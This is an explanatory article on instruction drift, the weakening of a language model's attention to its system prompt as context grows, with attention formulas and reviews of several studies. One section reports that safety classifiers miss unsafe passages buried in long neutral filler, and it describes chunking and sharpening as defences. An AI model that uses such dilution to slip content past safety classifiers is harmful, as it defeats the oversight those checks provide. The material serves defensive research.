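# Decay of attention to system-prompt instructions over long conversations

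## System prompts, attention and instruction drift

A system prompt is the set of instructions that the operator of a language model places at the start of the model's context, before any user message. It may assign a persona, set the language of the answers, rule out certain topics or specify how an agent should use its tools. It is meant to apply to everything that follows, which can be a few short messages or hundreds of thousands of words. However, models tend to follow the system prompt less well as a conversation or an agent run goes on, which researchers call instruction drift. Meanwhile, the system prompt receives a shrinking share of the model's attention, the operation that carries information from earlier text to later text. Since 2024, researchers have suspected that this shrinking share helps explain the drift.

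### One growing sequence

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes tokens as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model receives a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 steps.

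The sequence has a maximum length, called the context window. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. The system prompt, tool definitions, messages, tool results and the model's output all count toward the limit. Anthropic's current models have windows of one million tokens, so a system prompt of 1,000 tokens would fill 0.1% of the window. According to the same page, accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, which Anthropic calls context rot. Instruction drift seems related to context rot, though context rot also covers failures unrelated to the system prompt, such as missing a fact in a long document.

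A language model processes a chat as one sequence: the system prompt, the user's first message, the model's reply and so on, with marker tokens that show where each message begins and who wrote it. A turn is one message by one speaker, and a round is one message from each speaker. The roles are ranked by priority. In OpenAI's interface, according to Bolin, the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, assistant. The attention computation doesn't enforce this ranking, so the model has to learn in training that text near the front, after a certain marker, takes priority over later text.

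An agent run has the same layout and grows faster. Codex, the OpenAI coding agent that Bolin describes, sends the model a request, and the model may respond with a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. Codex runs the command, appends the output to the sequence and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which Bolin notes could take hundreds of tool calls. The system prompt can therefore be very far back in the sequence even when the user has typed only one line.

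System prompts are usually written once, at the front, partly because their instructions are meant to apply throughout the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. The other reason is that the provider can reuse computation it has already done when the beginning of a sequence stays exactly the same from one request to the next. Codex deliberately keeps each old sequence as an exact prefix of the new one for this reason. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* gives the same reason for placing the system prompt ahead of all messages. It also describes a newer option that lets developers append another system message partway through a conversation without changing the cached part.

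### What an attention head computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that most large language models still use. Inside a transformer, every token has a hidden state, which interpretability researchers also call the residual stream. It is a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token and changes as the computation proceeds. The list had 512 entries in the 2017 model and has 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. Most of the network works on each token's hidden state separately. Only attention moves information from one token to another, so a model can act on its system prompt only because attention carries the prompt's content to later tokens.

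The unit that does this is the attention head. Take one head and one token, at position *t*. The computation runs as follows.

1. The head multiplies each token's hidden state by three matrices that it has learned in training. This gives every token three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value.
2. The head compares the query of token *t* with the key of every token up to and including *t*. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the list's length. The result is the attention logit, a raw score for each earlier token.
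3. A function called softmax turns the logits into attention weights. It raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total.
4. The head multiplies each token's value by that token's attention weight and adds up the results. This weighted sum is what the head brings back to token *t*.

In symbols, with *q* for queries, *k* for keys, *v* for values and *d* for the length of a key:

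$$s_{t,i}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{s_{t,j}}},\qquad \text{output}_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i$$

Here *s* is the attention logit and *α* is the attention weight. The model masks tokens after *t* by setting their logits to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a weight of zero.

In a toy example, the context has four tokens, two from the system prompt "Speak French" and two from the greeting "Hello there". (A real context would also hold the role markers.) The head is working at the fourth token, whose query is (1, 1, 0, 2). The key of "French" is (1, 1, 0, 1), so their dot product is 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 4, and dividing by the square root of the vectors' dimension, also 4, gives a logit of 2. "Speak" has a logit of 1, and the two words of the greeting have 0 each. The powers of *e* are then about 2.72 for "Speak", 7.39 for "French"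 and 1 for each of the others, 12.11 in total. Dividing by that total gives attention weights of 0.22, 0.61, 0.08 and 0.08, so the head's output is mostly the value of "French".

The attention weights of one head at one token always add up to 1, so a token in the context can gain weight only if others lose it. The mask prevents system-prompt tokens from attending to anything that comes after them, so their keys and values are the same after a hundred thousand tokens of conversation as after a hundred. (This also lets providers reuse the computation.) The instructions therefore stay in the context unaltered. If they lose influence, the cause must lie in the queries that later tokens produce, in the other material that competes for weight, or in what the rest of the network does with the heads' output at those later tokens.

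### The prompt attention share

A transformer has many attention heads. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, so that different heads could attend to different tokens for different purposes. The layer combines the heads' outputs and adds the result to the token's hidden state. A small network then updates each hidden state separately, and the next layer repeats the process. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the final hidden state.

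Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. Information that one head retrieves from the system prompt can therefore remain in a token's hidden state for many layers, where heads at later tokens can pick it up.

To follow how much a model draws on its instructions, researchers add up the attention weights that go to them. The prompt attention share, written π(*t*), is the sum of the attention weights that token *t* gives to all the tokens of the system prompt:

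$$\pi(t)=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{system prompt}}\alpha_{t,i}$$

In the toy case, π(4) is 0.22 + 0.61 = 0.83 for a single head. Another head at the same token, one that attends mostly to the latest words, might give the prompt tokens 0.05 and 0.12, a share of 0.17. The average over the two heads would be 0.50, which is not close to either head's share. Any single figure for a whole model averages over heads and layers in this way, so it can stay level while a few heads that matter for the instructions attend to them much less, or fall while those heads attend to them as much as before.

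The share also measures only where the attention weight goes, not what it adds to the output. A token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing, even at a weight of 0.9. And since later tokens can store what they have read from the prompt, a head may recover the gist of an instruction from the middle of the conversation while giving the prompt itself no weight. π(*t*) is well defined and easy to compute for any model whose weights are public, but whether it tracks the influence of the instructions is an empirical question.

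### The first measurements of drift

Developers noticed this behaviour before there was a benchmark for it. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on that family of models, says that the early chat models tended to forget an initial instruction, such as to act as some public figure, after a few rounds of dialogue (the report calls them "turns"). In a small human evaluation, the opening message assigned the model an attribute, such as a hobby, and evaluators later asked about it ("What is your favorite hobby?"). The model answered correctly every time in round 2, in 10% of cases in round 4 and never in round 6. Meta then changed the training data using a method called Ghost Attention, after which the model still answered every such question correctly in round 20.

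That perfect score is limited evidence that the model keeps following its instructions, because the evaluation covered only hobbies and public figures, two of the three kinds of instruction used in Ghost Attention training. The evaluation also tested whether the model could state a fact from its instructions, which is easier than following them while the conversation is about something else.

Li and colleagues (2024) set out to measure the behaviour itself without using human judges or a commercial model as the grader. They give two copies of the same chat model different system prompts and supply an opening line. One copy plays the user, and the other plays the agent, which is tested on how well it follows its own system prompt. The copies exchange messages for eight rounds, and neither sees the other's system prompt.

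A conversation like this may not show whether the agent still follows its instructions, so Li and colleagues paired each system prompt with a probe question. At every round, they kept the conversation so far but replaced the user's latest message with the probe question. A short Python function then scored the agent's answer between 0 and 1. To take an invented example, if the instruction were to speak only French, the probe could be any everyday question, and the function could return a language detector's estimate of the probability that the answer is in French. The paper calls the average score at each round instruction stability, and drift is the decline in that score over the conversation.

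The agent gets the same probe question in round 1 and round 8, with only the conversation in between changing, so a lower score in round 8 can't come from a harder question. A fixed function also scores the same answer the same way every time, which matters because other researchers had found that language models, including commercial ones, have trouble judging whether an answer follows an instruction. However, this method limits the range of instructions that can be tested. A function can check an answer's language or format, but a few lines of Python can't score the tact, caution, or good judgement about when to hand a customer over to a human that many real system prompts ask for.

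The benchmark has 100 system prompts in five categories. Li and colleagues ran 200 conversations on LLaMA2-chat-70B, the largest Llama 2 chat model, and found significant drift within the eight rounds. So the problem Meta had described persisted in the released model, at least for this wider set of instructions. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 200 randomly drawn pairs of system prompts. It followed its instructions better than the Llama model did, but its score still dropped by 10%.

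As the agent followed its own system prompt less, it began to follow the other copy's system prompt rather than just returning to a neutral default. It had never seen that prompt, but it had seen a growing number of messages written under it. If one speaker has been told to write in verse, the context fills up with verse, and a language model is mainly built to continue text in the style of the text so far.

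This finding makes the scores harder to interpret. In a conversation between two instructed copies, a falling score could mean that the agent's own instruction was losing influence, that the agent was adopting the other copy's instruction, or both. Li and colleagues included a control in which the copy that plays the user has an empty system prompt, so any fall in the agent's score must have a cause other than a second instruction. The agent still reads the user's messages, however, so the control doesn't rule out an effect from another speaker's text.

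These results come from 2023 models and are weak evidence of how far a current model would drift in eight rounds. *Llama 2* reports a context window of about 4,000 tokens for the chat model, so a conversation that counted as long in these experiments would fill well under one percent of a million-token window. The users were also language models, whereas people change the subject, complain, paste in documents, and remind the model of what they asked for. However, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2026 study that found compliance fell as conversations grew longer across several model architectures, so the drift was not specific to one model family.

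### From drift to attention

Li and colleagues then looked inside the Llama model and found that the prompt attention share also fell from one round to the next. They wrote that this showed only that the two declines occurred together. The observation led them to hypothesize that attention decay, the fall of the prompt attention share as the context grows, may contribute to instruction drift. If so, restoring the lost attention should partly reverse the drift. They tested this with split-softmax, a method that raises the prompt's share while the model runs.

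The hypothesis is attractive because it offers a mechanism. If a model can follow its instructions only by attending to them, and it attends to them less as the conversation grows, its compliance should weaken. The hypothesis also suggests that drift could be repaired without retraining, and perhaps detected early, since an operator who can read the attention weights could see the system prompt's share fall before the outputs go wrong.

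In their conclusion, Li and colleagues trace the drift to something more fundamental than attention decay, a mismatch between training and use. Developers train models to continue text or to give one good reply, then deploy them in open-ended dialogue. If so, a model may drift because nothing in its training rewarded it for keeping to an instruction in the eighth round, and the prompt's falling share of attention would be one symptom among several. The agent's tendency to adopt the other speaker's instruction suggests imitation, which would grow stronger as examples accumulate in the context, whether or not the prompt keeps its share of attention. These explanations can all be partly right. Imitation and attention decay are especially hard to distinguish because the attention that the prompt loses shifts to other text, and much of it may go to the messages that the agent ends up imitating.

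A correlation across rounds can't settle whether the hypothesis is right, because almost everything in a conversation changes with its length. Other evidence needs to show how much of the fall in the prompt's attention share comes from a fixed number of prompt tokens competing with ever more text, and how much depends on what that text contains. It also needs to show whether the fall does any harm, since the model may have already copied what it needs from the prompt into later tokens. The most direct test is to change the attention while keeping the text the same. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment of this type and agrees with Li and colleagues on the cause, but treats attention weights on their own as a misleading proxy for how much of the prompt's influence survives. These positions are compatible, because attention could be the channel through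 which a system prompt loses its influence even if the prompt's attention share is a poor measure of how much it has lost.

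## Measurements of the attention a system prompt receives

The fall in attention that led to the attention-decay hypothesis was shown in one attention head of a small model. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B, the smallest Llama 2 model, and recorded the prompt attention share at every token of the agent's replies. Their figure shows head 11 of layer 24, one of the model's 1,024 heads. The model's context window of 4,096 tokens limited the length of the conversations.

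### Plateaus, drops and a 1/t curve

The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant within each reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Li and colleagues note that a head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would behave differently. Such a head would give a 50-token system prompt 17% of its attention after 300 tokens and 10% after 500, a 40% fall over a 200-token reply, regardless of who wrote the text. The plateaus in the early rounds are therefore the most informative part of the figure. A flat line in a late round is less informative because a 200-token reply after 2,000 tokens of conversation would lower an evenly spread share by only 9%.

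The curve has gaps where the user speaks, so it can't show whether the prompt's share of attention falls gradually through the user's message or drops once the reply begins. Either way, the share fell more across the user's turns than during the agent's.

Li and colleagues also compare LLaMA2-7B with its chat-tuned version. The chat model gave its system prompt a larger share of its attention, although that share still declined over the conversation. They attribute the larger share to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. But Meta's chat training also included example dialogues and Ghost Attention, a method designed to keep the model following an opening instruction, so the comparison can't isolate which part of the training made the difference. They also suggest that the larger share reduced drift, but the comparison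 doesn't show this because it includes only attention weights.

The drift scores came from a different model, the 70-billion-parameter chat version, which has 80 layers of 64 heads each. The paper's evidence for a link therefore combines a behaviour measured in one model with an attention head measured in another. The two declines may well occur together in both models, since Meta trained them in much the same way.

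*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* contains a simpler measurement. It used the version of Qwen2.5-0.5B without chat training, an open model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters. The input was a short prompt followed by a long passage of human-written Wikipedia text, with no turns or roles. The prompts were ordinary sentences rather than instructions.

In the model's first layer, attention to the prompt was on average proportional to 1/*t* up to *t* = 2,048, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt ended, so each doubling of *t* roughly halved the prompt's share. The paper checks this by multiplying the share by the total number of tokens, which should give a constant. From 64 tokens onward, the product stayed between 6 and 11, which at 2,048 tokens corresponds to a share of 0.3% to 0.5%. If the layer had spread its attention evenly, the product would have equalled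 the length of the prompt. The prompts in the paper's corpus experiments averaged roughly 30 tokens, so the first layer seems to have given them less than half an even share.

The share also swung by about 30% around the 1/*t* line. It fell by a quarter between 128 and 256 tokens, but by more than 60% between 512 and 1,024. The paper attributes these swings to how the model encodes the distance between tokens. A researcher who measured only two lengths could therefore conclude that attention decays slowly or very fast, depending on which two. In the second layer, the product rose from 12 to 17 between 128 and 2,048 tokens, so attention to the prompt shrank a little more slowly than 1/*t*.

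The smooth 1/*t* curve may not conflict with Li and colleagues' plateaus, because the two measurements differ in almost every respect. In a first layer, queries and keys depend only on the tokens and their positions, so no head there can favour the prompt because it is an instruction or because the model is currently obeying it. A head in layer 24 can, since its input hidden states already contain information about the conversation. Li and colleagues also tracked attention while the model wrote its own replies, whereas the Qwen model was reading someone else's prose. In both measurements, the prompt's share of attention fell as outside text accumulated.

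### A fixed passage in a growing input

Safety classifiers, which are language models trained to label a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe, have been tested on much longer inputs. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed a short passage in neutral Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 classifiers, the average detection rate for unsafe passages fell from 76% to 25%.

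For six of the classifiers, they also recorded attention from the last token of the input, where the model produces its verdict. They averaged it over all heads and layers and measured how much went to the unsafe passage, the filler, and everything else. As the input grew, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model, and attention to the filler rose. The text became 128 times longer, so attention to the passage would have fallen much further if it had been spread evenly.

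The passage that lost attention is content for the classifier to judge, so this does not measure what happens to a system prompt. The classifier's own instructions belong to "everything else", together with the token that marks the beginning of the sequence and the rest of the chat template. That group lost only a little attention in most of the models, which may mean that a system prompt can keep most of its share over tens of thousands of words. However, the first token often receives a lot of attention whatever the text, and the group also includes the template tokens right next to the verdict. Either could have kept the total steady while the instructions lost attention.

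The classifiers also detected unsafe passages more often at the very beginning or end of the input than in the middle. For prompts, this gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. A system prompt always comes at the beginning, but Chen and colleagues' averages cover five positions, three of them in the middle. The averages may therefore overstate how much detection would decline with input length for a passage at the beginning.

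To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues also filled the input with copies of the unsafe passage instead of Wikipedia text. Attention to the passage was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, because every added copy counted as part of the passage. But the detection rate still fell from 85% to 68%, a loss of 18 points compared with 51 points when the filler was neutral. So most of the loss with neutral filler came from the filler text, but length did some harm on its own.

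Two further experiments manipulated the classifiers' attention on inputs of 8,192 words or more. With the full input, the six models detected 48% of the unsafe passages. When the researchers hid everything except the passage and the template, detection rose to 70%. When they instead kept an equal amount of random filler, it fell to 24%. In the second experiment, they left the whole input visible and multiplied the verdict token's attention to the passage in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured it. Multiplying by eight raised detection by 6.4 points, while doing the same in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention in those heads matters for the verdict, but increasing it improved detection much less than hiding the rest of the input did.

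Chen and colleagues also developed two methods that, unlike boosting attention to the passage, don't require knowing where it is. One cuts the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, classifies each piece and reports the whole input as unsafe if any piece is. The other sharpens the softmax in the selected heads, which widens the gap between strongly and weakly attended tokens. Cutting raised the average score over five benchmarks by 22 points and sharpening raised it by 13, with settings chosen by input length and by whether the text was a prompt or a reply. Cutting takes more computation, and on the main benchmark it raised the false-alarm rate on safe inputs from 17% to 29%. It also suits classifiers better than chat models, because a classifier can reach a verdict from one unsafe piece, while a chat model usually needs the earlier messages to answer the latest one.

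### Agent runs

In an agent run, most of the added text is tool output, and much of it gets little attention. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* to decide which parts of a coding agent's history to keep when the context becomes too long. Their model was Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model. They split the history into blocks, such as a user message or a tool call with its result, and measured how much attention each block received from the tokens of the user's next request. By the last checkpoint of one coding session, the history held 28,309 tokens, and blocks containing 10% of those tokens received 65% of the attention to the history.

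This means that added tokens don't all dilute attention to the system prompt equally. Ten thousand tokens of directory listings may take less attention from it than a short error message that the agent is trying to fix. But the study doesn't measure how much attention the system prompt loses to either, because the researchers excluded system instructions from the blocks. The 65% is a share of the attention paid to the history, not of all attention.

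In this data, the user's messages are the closest thing to a system prompt, because they tell the agent what to do. Yang and colleagues ranked blocks by attention per token and gave the selection enough room to keep every user message and the latest edit to each file. The ranking still left out about 37% of the user messages, so their method keeps user messages whatever their score. In one session without this protection, the selection dropped the task description, and the agent invented a different bug and spent about twenty steps searching for files that didn't exist.

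Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, measured attention as agents chose actions. The agents performed simulated household tasks, science experiments and function calls, and wrote a chain of thought before each action. The researchers asked whether training on such reasoning makes the reasoning more useful or makes the model better at predicting the action without it. Averaged over all layers and heads, nearly 80% of the attention from action tokens went to what they call the prompt, rather than to the chain of thought. More than half of the positions with the highest attention were also in the prompt.

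The 80% covers attention to the whole "prompt", which here means everything before the chain of thought: the task description, the interaction history and the latest feedback from the environment. The history grows as the run continues, so the combined prompt's share of attention could rise while the original instructions lose most of theirs. Liu and colleagues deliberately report total attention without correcting for length, because the prompt's length is part of the advantage they want to explain. That is reasonable for their question, but it means the figure can't be used to estimate the system prompt's share of attention.

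### How the choices change the number

The five measurements differ in more than the model.

| Source | Model | Heads | Attention from | Longest context | Attention to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B, base and chat | One, in layer 24 | Tokens of the agent's replies | Up to 4,096 tokens | System prompt |
| *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* | Qwen2.5-0.5B, no chat training | First two layers | Tokens of a Wikipedia passage | About 2,048 tokens | Short opening sentence |
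| Chen and colleagues | Six safety classifiers | All | Last token of the input | 32,768 words | Unsafe passage, filler, everything else |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | All, in sampled layers | Tokens of the next user request | About 32,000 tokens | History without system prompt |
| Liu and colleagues | Agents trained on chains of thought | All | Action tokens | Up to 30 steps | Task, history and feedback combined |

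The choice of heads probably has the largest effect on the measurement. In Chen and colleagues' classifiers, 5% of the heads accounted for 28% to 52% of all attention to the unsafe passage, and the heads that favoured it most consistently were mostly in the middle and later layers. An average over all heads can hide what happens in these few, while a single head that shows the effect clearly may not be typical. Reporting the distribution over heads would avoid both problems and show whether the heads that attend most to the prompt early on also lose the most.

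Chen and colleagues compared each classifier with the general model it was built from and found that largely the same heads attended to the unsafe passage in both. At 32,768 words, however, the classifiers' top heads gave the passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the general models' top heads did. Li and colleagues similarly found that chat tuning raised the system prompt's share of attention. In both cases, training seems to have raised attention to the text the model needs for its task, without stopping the decline as the context grew.

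Researchers can add up attention or average it per token, depending on the question. The prompt attention share is a total, so it grows when the operator adds more text to the system prompt, even if the existing rules receive no more attention. A 3,000-token system prompt can have a large share while the one sentence that forbids giving medical advice gets almost no attention. An average per token corrects for length, but it makes a long block look unimportant when only a few of its words matter. A researcher would have to track a rule's tokens separately to find out whether that rule is losing attention.

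The measured share also depends on which token the attention comes from. Yang and colleagues kept 32 agent histories fixed and changed only the user's next request. Asking about a different file shifted 10.1% of the attention over the history, compared with 5.3% for rewording the request. A change of subject could likewise change the system prompt's share, even if the context gets no longer. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their drift benchmark by asking the same probe question in every round, but their attention curves follow the ordinary replies, whose subjects varied between rounds. Some of the drop between rounds could therefore reflect a change of subject, though this seems unlikely to explain a consistent fall over 12 conversations.

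The first token needs separate treatment because in many trained models it is an attention sink, a token that draws a lot of attention while carrying little information. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* tracked this during the training of Pythia-160m, a small open model with published checkpoints. Early in training, the first token received at most 0.3% of the attention in the layers measured. By the end, it received 5% to 10% in layers 5 to 11. Punctuation and other separators inside the prompt can also act as sinks.

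Since the system prompt comes first, the sink is either part of it or right next to it. Suppose the first token gets a constant 9% of the attention, while the rest of the system prompt falls from 10% to 1%. The prompt's measured share falls by about half, from 19% to 10%, if the researcher counts the first token as part of the prompt, but by 90% if the researcher excludes it. Li and colleagues' formula starts counting at the first token of the sequence, so their curve may understate how much attention the instructions lost. Reporting the first token separately would show whether it does, with almost no extra work.

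### Models without measurements

Of these five measurements, only Li and colleagues' isolates attention to a system prompt in a conversation. It covers one attention head in a 2023 model, and not the 70-billion-parameter model in which they measured drift. Chen and colleagues tested inputs about ten times as long, but grouped the system prompt with other tokens. None of the five used inputs close to the million-token context windows of current models.

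The leading commercial models are also missing from these measurements, because their interfaces don't expose attention weights. As a workaround, Yang and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, read the same transcripts and supply the attention scores. The agents performed about as well with these scores as with scores from their own attention. The small model's attention is therefore good enough for choosing which messages to keep, but it may not give a system prompt the same share as a closed model's attention does, and only the closed model's developer could check.

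The gap is wider for models in which some heads can't attend to the whole context. Chen and colleagues analysed only classifiers with full attention, and the 1/*t* argument in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* doesn't cover sliding-window attention, in which a head can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Once the conversation is longer than the window, such a head gives the system prompt a share of zero, regardless of training. In models that combine these heads with full-attention heads, the average share would then reflect the architecture as much as how the model treats its instructions.

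## Why the prompt's share of attention shrinks

The length of a system prompt is fixed, while the text after it keeps growing. Because the attention weights of a head add up to 1, every new token takes some weight from the tokens already in the context. This dilution would lower the prompt's share even if a model weighted all tokens equally. But trained models weight tokens unequally, and many current ones contain layers that can't attend to the whole context. The prompt's share can therefore fall much more slowly or more quickly than it would from dilution alone.

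### The dilution formula

Suppose the system prompt has *P* tokens, *t* more tokens have followed it, and a head gives all of them the same logit. Each token then has a weight of 1/(*P* + *t*), and the prompt attention share is

$$\pi(t)=\frac{P}{P+t}$$

Now suppose the logits of the prompt tokens are higher than those of the later tokens by *b*. A prompt token then counts *e*^*b* times as much as a later one:

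$$\pi(t)=\frac{Pe^{b}}{Pe^{b}+t}$$

For a prompt of 200 tokens, this gives the following shares.

| Later tokens | No advantage (*b* = 0) | Advantage of 3 (*b* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 9% | 67% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.4% |

Since *e*³ is about 20, an advantage of *b* = 3 makes the 200 prompt tokens count like 4,000. This only delays the decline. Once the later text is much longer than 4,000 tokens, each doubling of its length roughly halves the prompt's share. To keep the share constant while the later text grows tenfold, *b* would have to rise by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The prompt's keys never change, so *b* could rise only if later tokens had queries that matched the prompt better or keys that attracted less attention.

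The formula also holds when the logits vary from token to token, if *b* is defined as the logarithm of the ratio of the average *e*^*s* over the prompt tokens to the average over the later tokens. It is then exact for any head at any token, because it only rewrites the softmax. Attention decay therefore has two parts, which are dilution, the fall caused by a growing *t* while *b* stays constant, and the effect of any change in *b*.

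### What the dilution lemma proves

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* proves that, in a model with ordinary softmax attention over the whole context, the system prompt's share of attention must approach zero as the context grows. The proof requires every logit to lie between −*B* and *B* for some number *B* that doesn't depend on the context's length. Most current designs meet this requirement because the model rescales each hidden state to a standard size, then computes queries and keys from it using matrices that are fixed after training.

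A token has the largest possible weight when its own logit is *B* and all the others are −*B*. That weight is at most *e*^(2*B*)/(*P* + *t*), and adding it up over the prompt tokens gives the paper's dilution lemma:

$$\pi(t)\le\frac{Pe^{2B}}{P+t}$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as *t* grows, whatever the model has learned. So training can't make such a model give its system prompt a fixed minimum share of its attention, such as 10%, at every length.

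However, the lemma tells us almost nothing at the lengths people actually use. According to the paper, the gap between the highest and lowest logits for a query, Δ, can replace 2*B*. Even then, the bound drops below 100% only once *t* exceeds about *Pe*^Δ. In an untrained Pythia-160m, the median gap was about 2, so for a 200-token prompt the bound starts to matter after about 1,300 tokens. After training, the median gap was 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3, so the same prompt would need almost five billion later tokens before the bound mattered. In the deep layers, the gap was too large to measure with 32-bit arithmetic.

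The bound assumes the extreme case in which every prompt token has the highest logit and every later token has the lowest, so a gap of 17 between those extremes doesn't mean that the prompt's logits are 17 higher than the rest. In a real head, the highest logit may belong to an attention sink and the lowest to an irrelevant comma, with the prompt's tokens somewhere in between. The lemma therefore allows a trained model to resist dilution for a very long time, but gives no reason to expect it. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, the prompt received less than an even share of attention, and that share shrank at roughly the rate expected from dilution alone.

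### The cone theory

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which they distinguish the model's own text from the user's. They treat each token's hidden state as a vector. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains every positively weighted sum of its members. They prove that if the system prompt's vectors lie in or very near a narrow convex cone, the vectors of the tokens the model then generates also stay near it.

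The proof works as follows.

1. The prompt has far fewer tokens than the space has dimensions, so its arrows span only a small part of the space.
2. By assumption, the matrices that produce a head's output turn any arrow in the cone into another arrow in the cone.
3. Attention adds up these arrows with positive weights, so the result stays in the cone. The same holds for every further layer.
4. The next token's embedding is set equal to the final hidden state, rescaled to length 1. It therefore also lies in the cone, and the argument repeats for the token after it.

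The cone can widen a little for later tokens. If the prompt's arrows deviate from it by up to 10% of their length and spread up to 60 degrees from its axis, later tokens can deviate by about 20% under the theorem.

The vectors for user tokens can point in any direction, so they enlarge the cone. Li and colleagues show that if each vector's direction is random, about four user tokens per dimension will almost certainly make the cone fill the whole space. They attribute the drop in the prompt's share of attention between replies to this expansion.

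The result doesn't fit their experiment very well. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which has 8,192 dimensions, it requires about 32,800 user tokens, eight times the model's context window. Four tokens per dimension is a safe overestimate, but even under the exact formula behind it, random tokens have only an even chance of filling the space at 16,384 tokens, still four times the window. A second result covers smaller expansions. Each dimension that user text adds shrinks the original cone's share of the volume by a roughly constant factor. With a tolerance of 10%, three extra dimensions would cut that share to around a thousandth, which could happen within a single message.

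The model in these proofs is also much simpler than a transformer. It leaves out layer normalisation and the small network (MLP) that updates each hidden state after attention. Li and colleagues justify this by noting that both work on one token at a time, but the MLP can still push a hidden state out of the cone. Real user messages aren't random either, since someone who writes to a bank's chatbot will mostly use words related to the bank's system prompt.

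A more serious problem is that the theorem doesn't constrain the attention weights. The proof only needs them to be positive, so it also covers a head that spreads its attention evenly. In that head, the prompt's share falls as *P*/(*P* + *t*) throughout the model's reply, even though every new token stays in the cone. The cone's stability or expansion therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the prompt's share plateaus or drops. Li and colleagues describe the volume ratio as only intuitively similar to π(*t*) and acknowledge that they didn't track where the tokens lie within the cones.

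The theory still predicts that a long text will draw less attention away from the prompt if the model wrote it. A preliminary run in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* provides some indirect evidence against a large difference, because the prompt's trace in the hidden states faded at about the same rate whether the model or a human had written the text that followed. That run measured hidden states in small models without chat training, so it doesn't rule out a difference in a chat model's attention.

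### Do the plateaus rule out dilution?

Li and colleagues looked for a geometric explanation because uniform dilution doesn't explain the plateaus and drops in their curve. The plateaus in late rounds are weak evidence against uniform dilution, however. If attention were spread evenly, a 100-token reply that follows a 200-token prompt and 2,000 tokens of conversation would lower the prompt's share only from 9.1% to 8.7%.

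The prompt's share of attention can also look flat early on if a head attends strongly to the prompt. For example, during a 100-token reply that starts after only 100 tokens of conversation, the share falls from 67% to 50% with equal logits, but only from 98% to 95% if the prompt's logits are higher by 3. The plateaus are therefore evidence against equal logits, at least in the early rounds, but they are compatible with dilution in a head that attends strongly to its instructions.

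The drops are harder to explain by dilution. Each drop spans a user message, which the plot leaves out. If *b* were constant, a user message should lower the share about as much as a reply of the same length. The user and the agent were copies of the same model and probably wrote messages of similar length, yet the share fell mostly between replies. This suggests that *b* changed.

The prompt's share could change this way simply because the head attends more to the user's words than to the model's own. Suppose that a user token counts as much as a prompt token, that one of the model's own tokens counts a tenth as much, and that every message has 100 tokens. With a 200-token prompt, the share falls from 67% to 65% during the first reply, to 49% by the start of the second, and to 48% by its end. These invented numbers reproduce the plateaus and drops without any cones.

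Alternatively, the head's queries might change when a new reply begins, for instance because the topic has changed. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by recording attention to each speaker's messages separately and plotting the prompt's share during the user's turns too. Li and colleagues are right that uniform dilution doesn't describe this head, but their curve doesn't rule out dilution combined with an ordinary preference for some tokens over others.

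### Attention sinks

A softmax head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when nothing in the context is useful to it. Trained models often put the surplus on an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across all layers, and 83% in one layer.

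The first token is well suited to this role. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later token can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself, so its hidden state contains nothing from the rest of the text. Models also come to depend on it. Rizwan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model's predictions became much worse once the first few tokens dropped out of its memory. Keeping just four of them fixed the problem.

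A sink changes the shape of the dilution curve. If the sink counts as much as *K* ordinary tokens and the researcher doesn't include it in the prompt, the share becomes

$$\pi(t)=\frac{Pe^{b}}{K+Pe^{b}+t}$$

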